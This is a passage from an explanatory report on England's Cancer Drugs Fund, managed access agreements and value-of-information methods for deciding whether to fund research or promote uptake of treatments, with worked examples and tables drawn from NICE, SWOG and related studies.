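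Ministers meant the fund to last until 2014, when they planned to start setting drug prices according to benefit. They never introduced that pricing system, and extended the fund to March 2016 instead.

The fund could list drugs that NICE had not approved. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015), 51% of the patients the fund supported between April 2013 and March 2015 received drugs that NICE had appraised and not recommended. Another 32% received drugs that NICE was still appraising, and 17% received drugs it had not appraised. The fund was approving treatments that did not look cost-effective and getting no research in return, a combination that the 2012 checklist never supports.

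One drug, bevacizumab (Avastin), accounted for 19% of patients. The government had said that the fund would help people with rare cancers, but 59% of patients had bowel, prostate or breast cancer.

| Year | Budget | Cost | Patients approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 (six months) | £50m | £38m | 2,780 |
| 2011–12 | £200m | £108m | 11,800 |
| 2012–13 | £200m | £175m | 15,460 |
| 2013–14 | £200m | £231m | 19,560 |
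| 2014–15 | £280m | £416m | 24,780 |

By the last of these years the fund was supporting almost one in five patients who started a new chemotherapy treatment and was 48% over budget. As a result, NHS England, which had taken over the fund in 2013, put off some planned spending on primary care. More than half of the growth in the fund's cost since 2012–13 came from a rise in the average cost per patient, to £16,700.

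The panel that chose the fund's drugs had judged them only on clinical benefit. In late 2014 NHS England began to consider cost as well, and in March 2015 it removed 19 uses of drugs from the list. Patients already on those drugs could continue taking them. NHS England expected to save less than the £80 million it had forecast, because companies' appeals delayed some removals and doctors hurried to apply for some of the drugs before they were removed.

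### What did patients gain?

The Department of Health had planned to start collecting data on treatment and deaths in April 2012, but hospitals did not have to supply the data until April 2014. Even then, 93% of patient records for 2014–15 had no outcome summary, and the national dataset did not show which patients had been treated through the fund.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called this failure "unacceptable" in its press release (Wired-Gov, *Reform of cancer drugs fund must consider benefits to patients*, 2016). It also concluded that the fund had "cut across, rather than complemented" NICE's work (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NHS England has not managed Cancer Drug Fund properly, MPs say*).

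Without outcome data, researchers had to use trials to estimate the drugs' benefit. In work cited by the National Audit Office, Claxton and others suggested that patients gained about 3,000 QALYs in 2013–14, if the drugs extended life by three months on average. Dividing that year's cost by this figure gives £77,000 per QALY. They also suggested that other NHS services could have produced five times as much health with the money.

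*Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined 29 drugs that the fund covered for 47 uses in January 2015. It applied six criteria, including NICE's cost-effectiveness rules, real-world data, and American and European oncology societies' scales for grading clinical benefit. Trials had reported a statistically significant survival benefit for only 18 of the 47 uses, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Twenty-three uses met the American standard and nine met the European one. The paper concluded that the fund had not delivered meaningful value to patients or society.

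The lack of a demonstrated survival benefit is weaker evidence against a drug than it seems, because many cancer trials are too small or too short to measure survival well, and patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. The poor scores on the European scale are harder to dismiss, because the scale can also credit better quality of life and slower cancer growth.

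NHS England eventually dropped 24 of the 47 uses. Aggarwal said in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients'* (2017) that 18 of these reversals were based on evidence that existed before the fund began. Five years of paying for the drugs had therefore added little to what the NHS knew about them.

Delyth Morgan, head of the charity Breast Cancer Now, replied that many patients were alive because of the fund, though she also called it a sticking plaster, according to Cancer World's *Cancer drugs*. The fund may have kept some patients alive, but nobody had collected the data that could show how many.

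NICE then appraised the drugs left over from the old fund and approved most of them, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *NICE approves three quarters of drugs from the Cancer Drugs Fund*. These approvals are consistent with the earlier criticism, because a drug that was poor value can become good value at a lower price.

### The 2016 design

Under the new rules, NICE appraises every new cancer drug first. If the evidence is too uncertain for routine use, a committee can recommend the drug for the fund. The drug must have what *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* describes as "plausible potential" to be cost-effective, and more data must be able to resolve the uncertainty within a reasonable time.

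The company and NHS England then sign a managed access agreement, which has two parts. The data collection agreement specifies who may have the drug, which outcomes matter, who will collect the data and when collection ends. The commercial agreement sets a confidential price meant to protect the NHS against the uncertainty while the data are collected.

Data collection originally tended to last about two years. NICE now allows up to five, according to its *Managed access*, but wants each agreement to be as short as possible given the data needed. After data collection, NICE appraises the drug again and decides whether the NHS should fund it routinely.

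The fund has a fixed budget of £340 million a year. If spending exceeds it, the companies with drugs in the fund must repay the excess in proportion to their sales. The fund also pays for drugs that NICE has provisionally recommended, so patients don't have to wait for the final guidance.

Spending has stayed well below the limit. NHS England's *Cancer Drugs Fund activity update Q4 2023-24* puts total spending for that year at £247 million, including £227 million on managed access. In the first half of 2024–25, the fund spent £87 million.

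### Brentuximab vedotin, the first drug through

Brentuximab vedotin was the first drug to enter the new fund. It treats Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the fund covered it for patients with limited treatment options. Some of them respond well enough to have a stem cell transplant, which may cure them, so the drug's value depends partly on how many have one.

Under the agreement, the NHS collected data on whether patients had a transplant before or after the drug, and on their supportive care. In *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements*, Trigg, Barnish and colleagues (2023) describe the committee's main uncertainty as the proportion of treated patients, and conclude that the agreement did not address it. That may be too harsh, because the transplant data were clearly relevant to the drug's value. Trigg and colleagues found no other agreement that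 missed every uncertainty the committee had named.

NICE had recommended the drug for routine use by December 2018. Cancer Research UK's *The new Cancer Drugs Fund has quietly reached a significant milestone* (2018) presented this as proof that the model worked. It argued that without the fund, the company would have had to delay its submission while evidence built up, or risk rejection. The fund did get the drug to patients sooner, but a favourable second decision does not show that the new data caused it.

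### Who gets out, and when

By December 2024 companies and NHS England had signed 60 managed access agreements for cancer drugs:

| Position in December 2024 | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Recommended for routine use | 34 |
| Not recommended | 2 |
| Review ended because the company did not submit complete evidence | 2 |
| Licence withdrawn before the review | 1 |
| Data collection finished, new guidance due | 10 |
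| Still collecting data (implied) | 11 |

NHS England counts the first four rows as completed cases, which makes the success rate 34 out of 39, or 87%. NICE rejected only two drugs after looking at the new evidence.

Later figures are similar. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa) counted 24 re-appraisals between February 2022 and March 2025, of which 23 ended in a positive recommendation. Five of the drugs ended up with a narrower group of eligible patients, which the success rate does not show. *Trends and Drivers for in Cancer Drugs Fund Use* (Adkins, Greaves and Harris) found that 16 of 48 appraisals for the most common type of lung cancer up to June 2026 had put the drug in the fund. Three of those drugs were still in it, and NICE had recommended all the others.

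Drugs usually stay in the fund longer than planned. Simmons, Lilley and Lee (2022), in *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund*, found an average stay of 2.7 years, although the agreements allowed 1.8 years for data collection. In the more recent cases that Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa studied, the median time from entry to routine funding was 43.6 months, partly because re-appraisal takes time. A long stay does patients little harm while the fund is paying, but the NHS keeps spending on a drug whose value it has not established.

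### New data or a new price?

None of these studies counts how many decisions depended on the data and how many on a bigger discount. Outsiders cannot easily work this out because the prices are confidential. The available evidence suggests that data alone settled only a minority of cases.

Trigg and colleagues compared the first 39 data collection agreements with the 108 uncertainties that committees had said could affect cost-effectiveness, most often how long patients would live. Only 17 of the 39 agreements (44%) covered all of a drug's uncertainties. If uncertainties remain when an agreement ends, the company may have to offer a larger discount to compensate.

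NICE staff have begun checking what happened to such uncertainties. *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, by Okediji, Austin and colleagues, gives preliminary results from November 2026 for 12 randomly chosen cases with a total of 30 uncertainties. The new evidence had resolved 37%, partly resolved 17% and left 47% unresolved. In four cases the drug's effect compared with the alternative looked weaker than it had when the drug entered the Fund. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa are more positive, reporting that every re-appraisal at least partly addressed the original doubts, but they found that only five of 24 had no substantial uncertainty left. Since NICE recommended 23 of those 24 drugs, committees must often have accepted some remaining doubt, a lower price, or both.

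New data can also lead to a lower price. Suppose a committee expected a drug to add 0.5 QALYs and the new data show 0.4. At £30,000 per QALY, the drug is worth £3,000 less per patient. If the company cuts its price by that much, NICE can recommend the drug and the NHS has benefited from the data, although the official figures would be the same if nothing had changed. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the research was useful. The data may have led to the discount, or NICE might have got the same discount at the start.

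### The NHS data that committees rarely used

The fund draws on further follow-up from clinical trials, many of which were already running when a drug entered the fund. Its other main source of evidence is the Systemic Anti-Cancer Therapy dataset, a national record of cancer drug treatment that shows how long NHS patients stayed on a drug and how long they lived.

The fund can pay for a drug without stopping the research because the trials are already running. If a trial has already enrolled its patients, wider access will not prevent them from joining, though some in the comparison group may still switch to the drug. The trial would probably have produced results without the fund, in which case the fund mainly provides earlier access. Only the treatment records exist because the NHS is using the drug.

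*Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies and assessment groups rarely used these records to update the economic model. NICE's Decision Support Unit, a team of academic advisers, tried this for 11 past appraisals. It took survival and time on treatment from the NHS records and assumed each drug's relative advantage was the same as in its trial. NHS patients typically did not live as long as trial patients, and often spent less time on treatment.

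The cost per QALY rose by at least 20% in five of the 11 cases and almost tripled in one of them. Shorter treatment sometimes offset shorter survival, so the figure changed by less than 5% in four cases. The cost per QALY fell by 22% for tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia. The advisers judged that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five cases.

That share is probably too high for the fund as a whole, because the advisers chose drugs whose NHS results seemed to differ from the trial results. The method also can't test the trial's comparison between treatments, since the records supplied to NICE usually cover only patients on the new drug. Still, committees should have seen these figures if they could have changed close to half of the decisions examined. Claire and colleagues recommend that companies routinely include such an analysis or explain why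 they have not.

### Entry without a value-of-information calculation

As with its other research-linked recommendations, NICE does not require a formal value-of-information analysis before a drug enters the fund. In its feasibility assessment, NICE considers whether data collection is practical, whether it could resolve the key uncertainties, and whether it would overburden patients or the health service. NICE can answer these questions without estimating how much health patients could gain from the data.

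Counting uncertainties is not a good substitute for estimating EVPPIs because it treats every uncertainty alike, as the percentages from Okediji and colleagues do. For clopidogrel, an agreement that settled only the effect on mortality would have been far more useful than one that settled only quality of life. A committee with EVPPIs could drop outcomes that were unlikely to change its decision and collect better data on the rest.

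A drug can pass the "plausible potential" test and still be poor value on average at the interim price. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence is worth the overpayment, because the discount is confidential. The rebate caps the fund's total spending but does not make each drug good value.

### Is the early access worth it?

The fund's supporters point mainly to the more than 64,000 patients who got access to drugs through managed access agreements between July 2016 and December 2024, at what NHS England calls significantly discounted prices. If NICE had rejected these drugs, many of those patients could not have waited three years for better evidence. The new fund also requires a second decision, which the old one never did.

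Drug companies have a different complaint, that some drugs should never have gone into the fund. Writing for the industry's trade body in *Could more medicines be recommended for routine commissioning*, Jordan cited an analysis the trade body had commissioned, which suggested that more drugs could go straight to routine use. Simmons and colleagues found that the estimated gain in life expectancy was 1.46 years when drugs left the fund, 12% larger than when they entered, so early forecasts had been slightly cautious on average.

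Such an average can hide large errors in both directions, and the later estimates still rely partly on projecting survival beyond the data. Companies also have an interest in skipping a stage that may end in a lower price. But if a committee can predict that the data won't change its decision, the industry is right that collecting them is a waste. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa similarly ask whether the fund should take fewer drugs, choosing those with the largest uncertainties.

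NICE seems to be using the fund less. Paul, Wakefield and colleagues (2025), in *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability*, found that entries peaked between 2017 and 2019 and have since declined, as the NHS became more flexible about commercial deals. The average number of uncertainties per appraisal rose slightly after 2022, so the evidence had not improved. The NHS appears to be settling more cases with an upfront discount, which is quicker but leaves it knowing less about what the drugs do.

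### Beyond cancer

Richard Sullivan, who worked on the 2017 study with Aggarwal, accepted that the redesign had fixed some of the old fund's faults but asked why cancer medicines should get special treatment. The Innovative Medicines Fund, which opened in 2022, partly addresses this concern by offering managed access to medicines for other diseases, with its own budget of £340 million a year. NICE lists gene therapies for haemophilia B and beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, among the medicines in managed access. Surgery, radiotherapy and other kinds of care still have no equivalent fund.

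Gene therapies are harder to fit into the design than most cancer drugs. A patient receives the treatment once, at a very high price, and the main question is whether the benefit lasts for decades. Five years of data can show an early failure but not a lifelong cure. If NICE then rejects the therapy, the NHS can stop treating new patients, but it can recover past payments only if the contract provides for refunds.

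The higher cost-effectiveness threshold of 2026 could increase or reduce the number of medicines entering both funds. Some medicines that would have needed managed access may now qualify immediately for routine use, while others that were too expensive to be plausibly cost-effective may become candidates for managed access. NICE is reviewing its managed access programme internally, and the full results from Okediji and colleagues will inform that review.

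## Comparing the value of research with the value of wider use

Evidence improves health only if people act on it, just as a rule for AI companies reduces risk only if they comply. A NICE recommendation can require the NHS to fund a treatment, but doctors don't have to prescribe it. A payer can therefore spend money either on more research into a treatment or on getting the treatment that already looks best to more patients.

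Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, measured the value of research and the value of wider use on the same scale. The value of implementation is the expected gain from giving a recommended treatment to everyone who should receive it.

### The two-by-two table

The framework combines two levels of information with two levels of uptake. One of its examples is orlistat, an obesity drug that NICE had recommended and that about half of eligible patients were taking. These are the expected net benefits per patient at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY:

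| | Present information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Present uptake (50.4%) | A: £82 | B: £82 |
| Perfect uptake | C: £163 | D: £187 |

In cell C, every patient gets the option that looks best on present evidence, which is orlistat. In cell A only 50.4% do, so the average is 50.4% of £163. In cell D the payer knows the truth and every patient gets whichever option is really best. In cell B the payer also knows the truth, but Fenwick and colleagues assume at first that doctors carry on as before, so B equals A. The differences between the cells give three values:

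- EVPI = D − C = £24
- Value of implementation = C − A = £81
- Combined value = D − A = £105

The standard EVPI compares only the two cells in the bottom row, so it assumes that every patient gets the chosen option both before and after the research. In the top row, perfect information is worth nothing (B − A = 0) because nobody acts on it.

That is an extreme assumption, and Fenwick and colleagues later relax it. Publishing results usually changes practice to some extent, which makes B larger than A. But B can also be smaller than A if, for example, stronger evidence that a drug works leads doctors to prescribe it more even though it costs too much for its benefit.

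Multiplying by the number of patients over eight years gives the most that research or better uptake could be worth:

| NICE recommendation | Patients treated as recommended | EVPI | Value of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use orlistat for obesity | 50% | £2.0m | £6.8m |
| Use zanamivir for flu in high-risk patients | 0.3% | £5.6m | £6.6m |
| Do not remove healthy wisdom teeth | 20% | £0 | £5.7m |

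Wisdom teeth are the clearest case. It was almost certain that removing healthy ones was a waste, so another trial would have had no value, but surgeons were still removing them from four in five of these patients. The models were simplified and served mainly to demonstrate the method.

The value of implementation per patient is the share of patients who miss out on the recommended treatment multiplied by its average net benefit. It is therefore zero when a treatment only just breaks even, and the EVPI tends to be high at that point. Research is usually worth more than promotion for a drug priced close to the threshold, while promotion is usually worth more for a highly cost-effective drug that few patients get. For orlistat, the EVPI would exceed the value of implementation only if uptake were above about 85%.

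### A trial or a training programme?

These values are upper limits, but a payer has to choose between real projects. In the earlier trial example, the new treatment had an average net benefit of £200 per patient. The trial with 200 patients per arm cost £1.10 million and reported after four years. Suppose some doctors follow the payer's recommendations and the rest use current care whatever the evidence. A training programme costing £0.6 million could immediately raise the share of patients whose doctors follow the recommendations to 90% and keep it there for ten years.

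If that share is now 40%, the programme gets the new treatment to another 50% of patients. With 16,630 discounted patients over ten years, the gain is 50% × £200 × 16,630, or £1.66 million. The trial would be worth £1.80 million with full uptake, but only 40% of patients have doctors who would act on its results, so it is worth £0.72 million.

| Net gain after costs | 40% follow recommendations now | 80% follow recommendations now |
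|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | −£0.38m | +£0.34m |
| Training programme alone | +£1.06m | −£0.27m |
| Both | +£1.58m | +£0.25m |

The programme is the better single investment if the starting share is below about 68%, and the trial is better above that. At 40%, the trial is not worth its cost on its own. It becomes worth running alongside the programme, which more than doubles the number of patients who would benefit from the trial's results, so the payer should do both.

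The ceilings would have been a poor guide here. With a starting share of 40%, the EVPI is £5.1 million and the value of implementation is £2.0 million, which seems to favour research. But the trial's results arrive late and leave some doubt, and the trial costs more than the programme.

### Adjusting the value of a trial for uptake

A funder can also include a forecast of uptake in the EVSI, the expected gain from a particular study. *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) does this for a trial comparing cisplatin and carboplatin, two chemotherapy drugs for advanced lung cancer. About half of patients were receiving each drug. Cisplatin looked better by about £680 per patient, but the probability that it was better was only 58%.

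With full uptake, a trial with 450 patients per arm was worth £25.0 million over five years. After talking to experts in cancer commissioning, Andronis and Barton assumed instead that use of whichever drug the trial favoured would grow by five percentage points a year, from 50% to 75%. The value fell to £8.0 million. A trial costing £10 million would therefore lose about £2 million, whereas the standard calculation, which assumes full uptake, showed a gain of £15 million.

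The result depends heavily on the time horizon. Over ten years the adjusted value is £14.3 million, so the same trial would be worth its cost. None of these figures seems to allow for the years the trial would take.

In this method, uptake grows at the same rate whether the trial's result is narrow or overwhelming. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* builds on earlier work by Willan and Eckermann to make uptake depend on the strength of the evidence.

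Suppose that nobody uses a new treatment if the probability that it is cost-effective is below 60% after the trial, and that uptake rises in a straight line from zero at 60% to full use at 100%. A 62% probability would lead to 5% uptake, and a 95% probability would lead to 88%. The standard EVSI calculation assumes full use in both cases. A rule like this favours larger trials, because they produce strong results more often. The rule is still a guess about how doctors behave, and many may pay more attention to the clinical result than to the probability of cost-effectiveness.

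### Prostate cancer: a high ceiling and no obvious study

*Value of information and value of implementation* (Hoomans, Fenwick and colleagues, 2008) applied the framework to advanced prostate cancer that no longer responds to hormone treatment. The main choice was between two chemotherapy drugs, docetaxel and mitoxantrone, each taken with a steroid. The EVPI was over £13 million and the value of implementation over £4 million, so research appeared to have the greater potential value.

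The high EVPI is unsurprising because the decision was close. In their assessment for NICE, *A systematic review and economic model of the clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness*, Collins, Fenwick and colleagues (2007) estimated that docetaxel cost about £33,000 per QALY compared with mitoxantrone, just above the £30,000 threshold.

But Collins and colleagues considered several options for further research and found few obvious opportunities. They recommended measuring patients' quality of life with a standard questionnaire, which would probably capture only part of the £13 million. If there is no good study to fund, a payer might reasonably spend on increasing uptake instead, even though the maximum value of research is three times as high.

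The cost of changing practice can also affect which drug a payer should recommend. *Addressing decisions about clinical guidance and its active implementation* gives preliminary results for the same decision, assuming that the cost and effect of promotion differ between drugs. At thresholds between £25,000 and £32,000, a payer that chose the drug first and considered promotion afterwards would recommend mitoxantrone with no promotion, while one that decided both together would recommend docetaxel with active promotion.

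### Research as a way to change practice

A large trial can persuade doctors who ignored a small one, so research may raise uptake as well as reduce uncertainty. Fenwick and colleagues accept this but argue that changing behaviour is not the main reason for clinical research, and that research may not be a cheap way to do it. If doctors already have good enough evidence, a reminder or a training course may work as well as another trial.

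*Assessing the Expected Value of Research Studies in Reducing Uncertainty* (Grimm, Dixon and Stevens, 2017) adds the expected gain from higher uptake to the standard EVSI and concludes that the EVSI alone is too low. The lung cancer analysis found the opposite. Grimm and colleagues say that analysis's adjusted figure measures only a change in uptake and has nothing to do with uncertainty.

The published lung cancer totals do not support that criticism. Moving patients to cisplatin at the same pace without a trial would be worth £2.2 million. The other £5.8 million of the £8.0 million comes from moving them to whichever drug the trial favours, so it is a gain from information. Adding the uptake gain to the standard EVSI, as Grimm and colleagues propose, would give £27.2 million. That is too high for this forecast because it counts the full benefit of the trial's information for every patient,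 although at least a quarter would still get the wrong drug.

Willan and Eckermann made a different objection, that the standard EVSI in the lung cancer analysis compared the trial with using the worse drug. Andronis and Barton replied in *Adjusting Expected Value of Sample Information Using Realistic Expectations around Implementation* (2016) that they had compared the trial with giving everyone the drug that looked better on present evidence. Their published figures confirm this.

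Even so, the standard EVSI can be too low. If the lung cancer trial moved every patient to the better drug at once, it would be worth £34.0 million compared with keeping the 50–50 split, because it would also correct the existing underuse of that drug. By the published totals, the standard figure of £25.0 million is too low if the favoured drug's share averages more than about 87% over the five years, and too high if it averages less. Both sides can therefore be right, depending on how much a trial changes practice and what would have happened without it.

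Grimm and colleagues tested their approach on an unnamed screening test for the risk of premature birth. The test saved money and improved health, and there was little doubt about either. The EVPI was only about £0.22 million over five years, but perfect uptake was worth £33.1 million. Three experts expected use to level off at around 30% of what was desirable, partly because the organisations that paid for the test would not receive the savings.

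The team valued two possible studies at about £0.10 million and £0.17 million, nearly all of it from higher uptake. At an assumed cost of £0.3 million each, neither was worthwhile. However, the team appears to have counted low uptake twice. The gains of £9 and £14 per patient are already averages across all eligible women, including those who never get the test, but the team multiplied them by uptake again to get the totals. Without that step, the studies would be worth roughly £0.9 million and £1.3 million, more than their assumed cost.

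These figures also rest on three people's forecasts, and they assume that uptake rises by the same amount whatever the studies find. Even if the higher figures are right, both studies together would capture only a small part of the £33.1 million. More evidence is little help to a hospital that can't afford the test, so a change in who pays might achieve far more.

### What do uptake programmes achieve?

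To compare a trial with an uptake programme, a payer needs to know how much the programme would change practice and what it would cost. There is little evidence on either. *Systematic review of economic evaluations and cost analyses of guideline implementation strategies* (Vale, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) found very few satisfactory evaluations of ways to get doctors to follow guidelines, and no study with reasonably complete costs.

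A later review, *Use of health economic evaluation in the implementation and improvement science fields*, found 30 economic studies, 14 about implementation and 16 about improving services. The most common subject was a change in staffing, especially moving care from doctors to nurses. Such studies are of limited help to a payer that wants to know whether training or reminders would get a recommended drug to more patients.

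The payer also has to forecast what would happen without a programme. Whyte, Dixon and Faria (2016), in *Estimating the Cost-Effectiveness of Implementation*, studied a blood test for heart failure that NICE had recommended in 2010. The value of promoting the test fell over time as its use spread anyway.

This can easily reverse a decision. In the worked example, the training programme gained £1.06 million after costs when the starting share was 40%, but only because that share would otherwise have stayed the same for ten years. If it would have risen steadily to 90% within five years without the programme, the programme would bring forward about £0.55 million of benefit, slightly less than it costs.

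Whyte and colleagues think these calculations can still inform decisions when data are sparse. One use is to work out how much the £0.6 million programme must raise uptake to pay for itself, which is 18 percentage points if uptake would otherwise stay the same. A payer that doubts whether training can do that could try it in a few regions first and compare prescribing there with prescribing elsewhere.

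## Using value of information to choose which research to fund

A public research funder usually gets more worthwhile proposals than it can pay for. In principle, it could estimate what each study is worth to future patients and choose the ones that offer the most for the money. Researchers have tested this idea with British and American funding committees several times since 2002, but the estimates have rarely changed what the committees did.

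### How funders usually decide

Most funders rely on expert committees to choose which research to fund. In *Value of Information: A Tool to Improve Research Prioritization and Reduce Waste*, Minelli and Baio (2015) argue that this process tends to be opaque and that special interest groups may have too much influence over it.

Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme funds research for the NHS. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) describes how the programme chose topics at the time. Individuals and organisations suggested questions, and three advisory panels picked the promising ones. Staff wrote a short summary of each, called a vignette, which the panels used to recommend topics. A strategy group made the final selection, and a board then assessed proposals from research teams.

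Members of SWOG, an American network of cancer researchers funded by the National Cancer Institute, propose trials. An executive committee scores each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, considering its scientific strength, feasibility, overlap with other trials and likely effect on patients. The committee sends the best proposals to the institute.

Some funders give priority to research on the diseases that cause the most illness and death. Claxton and colleagues think this is a poor guide, because a study is useful only if it informs a particular decision. A common disease may already have one treatment that is clearly best, while doctors treating a rarer disease may have little basis for choosing between two.

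Funders could use the EVPI to rule out topics before anyone writes a proposal, EVPPIs to see what kind of study to commission, and the EVSI to help compare finished proposals. Hall, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *The use of early decision modelling and value of information analysis*, tested the method inside a trial, where early data would inform the decision to stop or continue.

### Two British pilots

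In 2002 and 2003, Claxton and colleagues prepared analyses for the Health Technology Assessment programme's panels and strategy group. Two were about manual chest physiotherapy, one for asthma and one for chronic lung disease. The others dealt with screening for macular degeneration, a cause of sight loss, and long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks.

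In the antibiotics analysis, the EVPI across eight groups of children was £4.6 million at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY. Nearly half of that, £2.24 million, came from three-year-old girls whose urine did not flow back towards the kidneys. Research on boys alone was probably not worth its cost. Evidence on how well the antibiotics worked over longer periods would have been the most useful, so another six-month trial was unlikely to be worthwhile.

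Of 21 panel members asked how much the model had contributed to their decision, nine answered "not at all", the lowest score, and three gave one of the top two scores. They were more positive about how helpful such models could be in the future, with eight giving one of the top two scores.

One panel did change its decision on screening for macular degeneration. The programme's staff thought it might have done so because it had re-examined the research question carefully, not because of the model. The scores support that view, since six of the panel's ten members said the model had contributed nothing.

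In the companion pilot for NICE, *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) analysed six topics in about five weeks. They were much faster because they started from existing models, and the people who had built those models did the new work.

The EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for liquid-based cytology, a cervical screening method, to £865 million for the choice of drugs to prevent further strokes and heart attacks in stroke patients. The low figure for cytology suggested that the existing recommendation for more research on it should not be a priority. But NICE had no research budget, so it could only try to persuade funders such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust.

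Carlson, Kim and colleagues report in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (2018) that the British committees found the results interesting and potentially useful, but that the results did not affect their decisions. The screening panel is at most a partial exception.

### A slow start in the United States

In *Value of Information Analysis within a Stakeholder-Driven Research Prioritization Process*, Carlson, Thariani and colleagues (2013) tried the method on three kinds of cancer test. Thirteen people, including patient advocates, insurers and cancer doctors, ranked the tests as research topics for SWOG, then ranked them again after seeing the EVPI of each.

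Blood tests for the return of breast cancer moved from third place to second, ahead of a genetic test used to choose drugs for advanced lung cancer. The figures explain why:

| | Breast cancer blood tests | Lung cancer genetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the present choice is wrong | 43% | 11% |
| Average loss per patient if it is wrong | $11,700 | $1,600 |
| Patients over ten years | 416,746 | 170,253 |
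| EVPI | $2.1 billion | $33 million |

Some participants had thought of the blood tests as an old technology that doctors used inappropriately. The analysis persuaded them that it was worth studying whether the tests helped patients or wasted money. Seven of the 13 said the results had changed their rankings, and all 13 would use such results again. However, they only advised SWOG and had no research money to allocate.

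The exercise cost about $250,000. Seven researchers spent an average of 40% of their time on it for seven months, or about 20 months of full-time work for three topics. The cost is small compared with that of a large trial, but a committee that reviews proposals every few weeks cannot wait seven months.

Two other American organisations were interested. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which sponsors reviews of medical evidence, commissioned two case studies, one on heart disease and one on uterine fibroids. AHRQ's *Evaluating the Potential Use of Modeling and Value-of-Information Analysis* (2011) reports that participants found the models helpful, but none thought modelling alone could replace discussion.

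Congress had barred the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a research funder, from using a threshold in dollars per QALY to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. *Value of Information and Research Prioritization* (2012), a PCORI workshop presentation, concluded that the institute could probably still use QALYs to choose which research to fund, but raised the question of whether it needed or wanted to.

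### Quicker methods

Most of the time in an analysis goes into building the model, so researchers looked for ways to avoid building a full one. Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, written for AHRQ, that some trials already measure everything the decision depends on. If a trial recorded both QALYs and costs, the analyst can repeatedly resample its patients to see how uncertain the average net benefit is, and calculate the EVPI from that.

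This minimal modelling works best when a treatment's effects appear within the trial. Meltzer and colleagues applied it to antibiotics for acute sinusitis, which is usually over quickly, and to drugs for advanced pancreatic cancer, where survival is usually short. A treatment for diabetes would need a longer projection. The PCORI presentation compared the options like this:

| Method | Speed | Transparency | Risk of major errors | Where it applies |
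|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a full model | Slow | Low | Low | Widely |
| Shortened model | Moderate to slow | Moderate | Moderate | Widely |
| Minimal or no modelling | Moderate | High | Low | Not to chronic conditions |
| Limits based on burden of disease and a plausible effect | Fast | High | Moderate | Widely |
| Formula that assumes a standard distribution | Fast | High | High | In limited cases |

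Analysts can also start from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. Suppose 10,000 people a year have an emergency that kills 10% of them. The pooled estimate is that a cheap drug multiplies the risk of death by 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.08. Giving everyone the drug would prevent about 96 deaths a year on average, but there is a 13% chance that it increases deaths. Perfect information would prevent about six more deaths a year on average, because doctors would stop using the drug if it increased deaths.

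If nobody is using the drug yet, adopting it now would save about 15 times as many lives as perfect information could add. A reviewer might still ask for another trial because the confidence interval includes 1, the value that indicates no effect. The case for research is stronger if the drug has serious side effects. If they meant the drug had to prevent at least 50 deaths a year to be worth using, perfect information would be worth as much as preventing 16 deaths a year.

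This calculation needs no QALYs and no model of the disease, so it would avoid PCORI's legal problem. But it leaves out disability among survivors, unless the trials measured that too.

The *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) uses a similar approach for research on how to run trials, such as ways of recruiting more patients. The guidance already had five criteria for deciding whether to test a method again. Evidence on these methods is so scarce that researchers following the five criteria would hardly ever stop testing one, so the update adds a sixth, based on value of information and calculated from meta-analysis results.

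### Nine real proposals

*Feasibility and Acceptability of Minimal Modeling Value of Information Analyses* (Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that cut the work for SWOG to less than a week per proposal for one researcher. The method uses a small model fitted to the trial's main outcome, such as the time before the cancer grows, and takes most of its figures from the proposal's own sample-size calculation. It also accounts for how often past SWOG trials succeeded, to avoid relying on applicants' hopes for a new drug. The method worked for eight of nine old proposals.

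Carlson and colleagues then tried it on live decisions. Between February 2015 and December 2016, SWOG's executive committee scored nine proposals before and after seeing the estimates:

| Cancer and trial phase | Estimated value of the trial | Score before (1 is best) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown origin, phase 3 | +$16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Breast, phase 2 | +$2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.88 |
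| Bladder, phase 3 | +$2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic, phase 2 | +$0.73bn | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, phase 2 | −$0.03bn | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, phase 3 | −$0.07bn | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric, phase 2 | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal, phase 2 | −$1.1bn | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal, phase 2 | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 |

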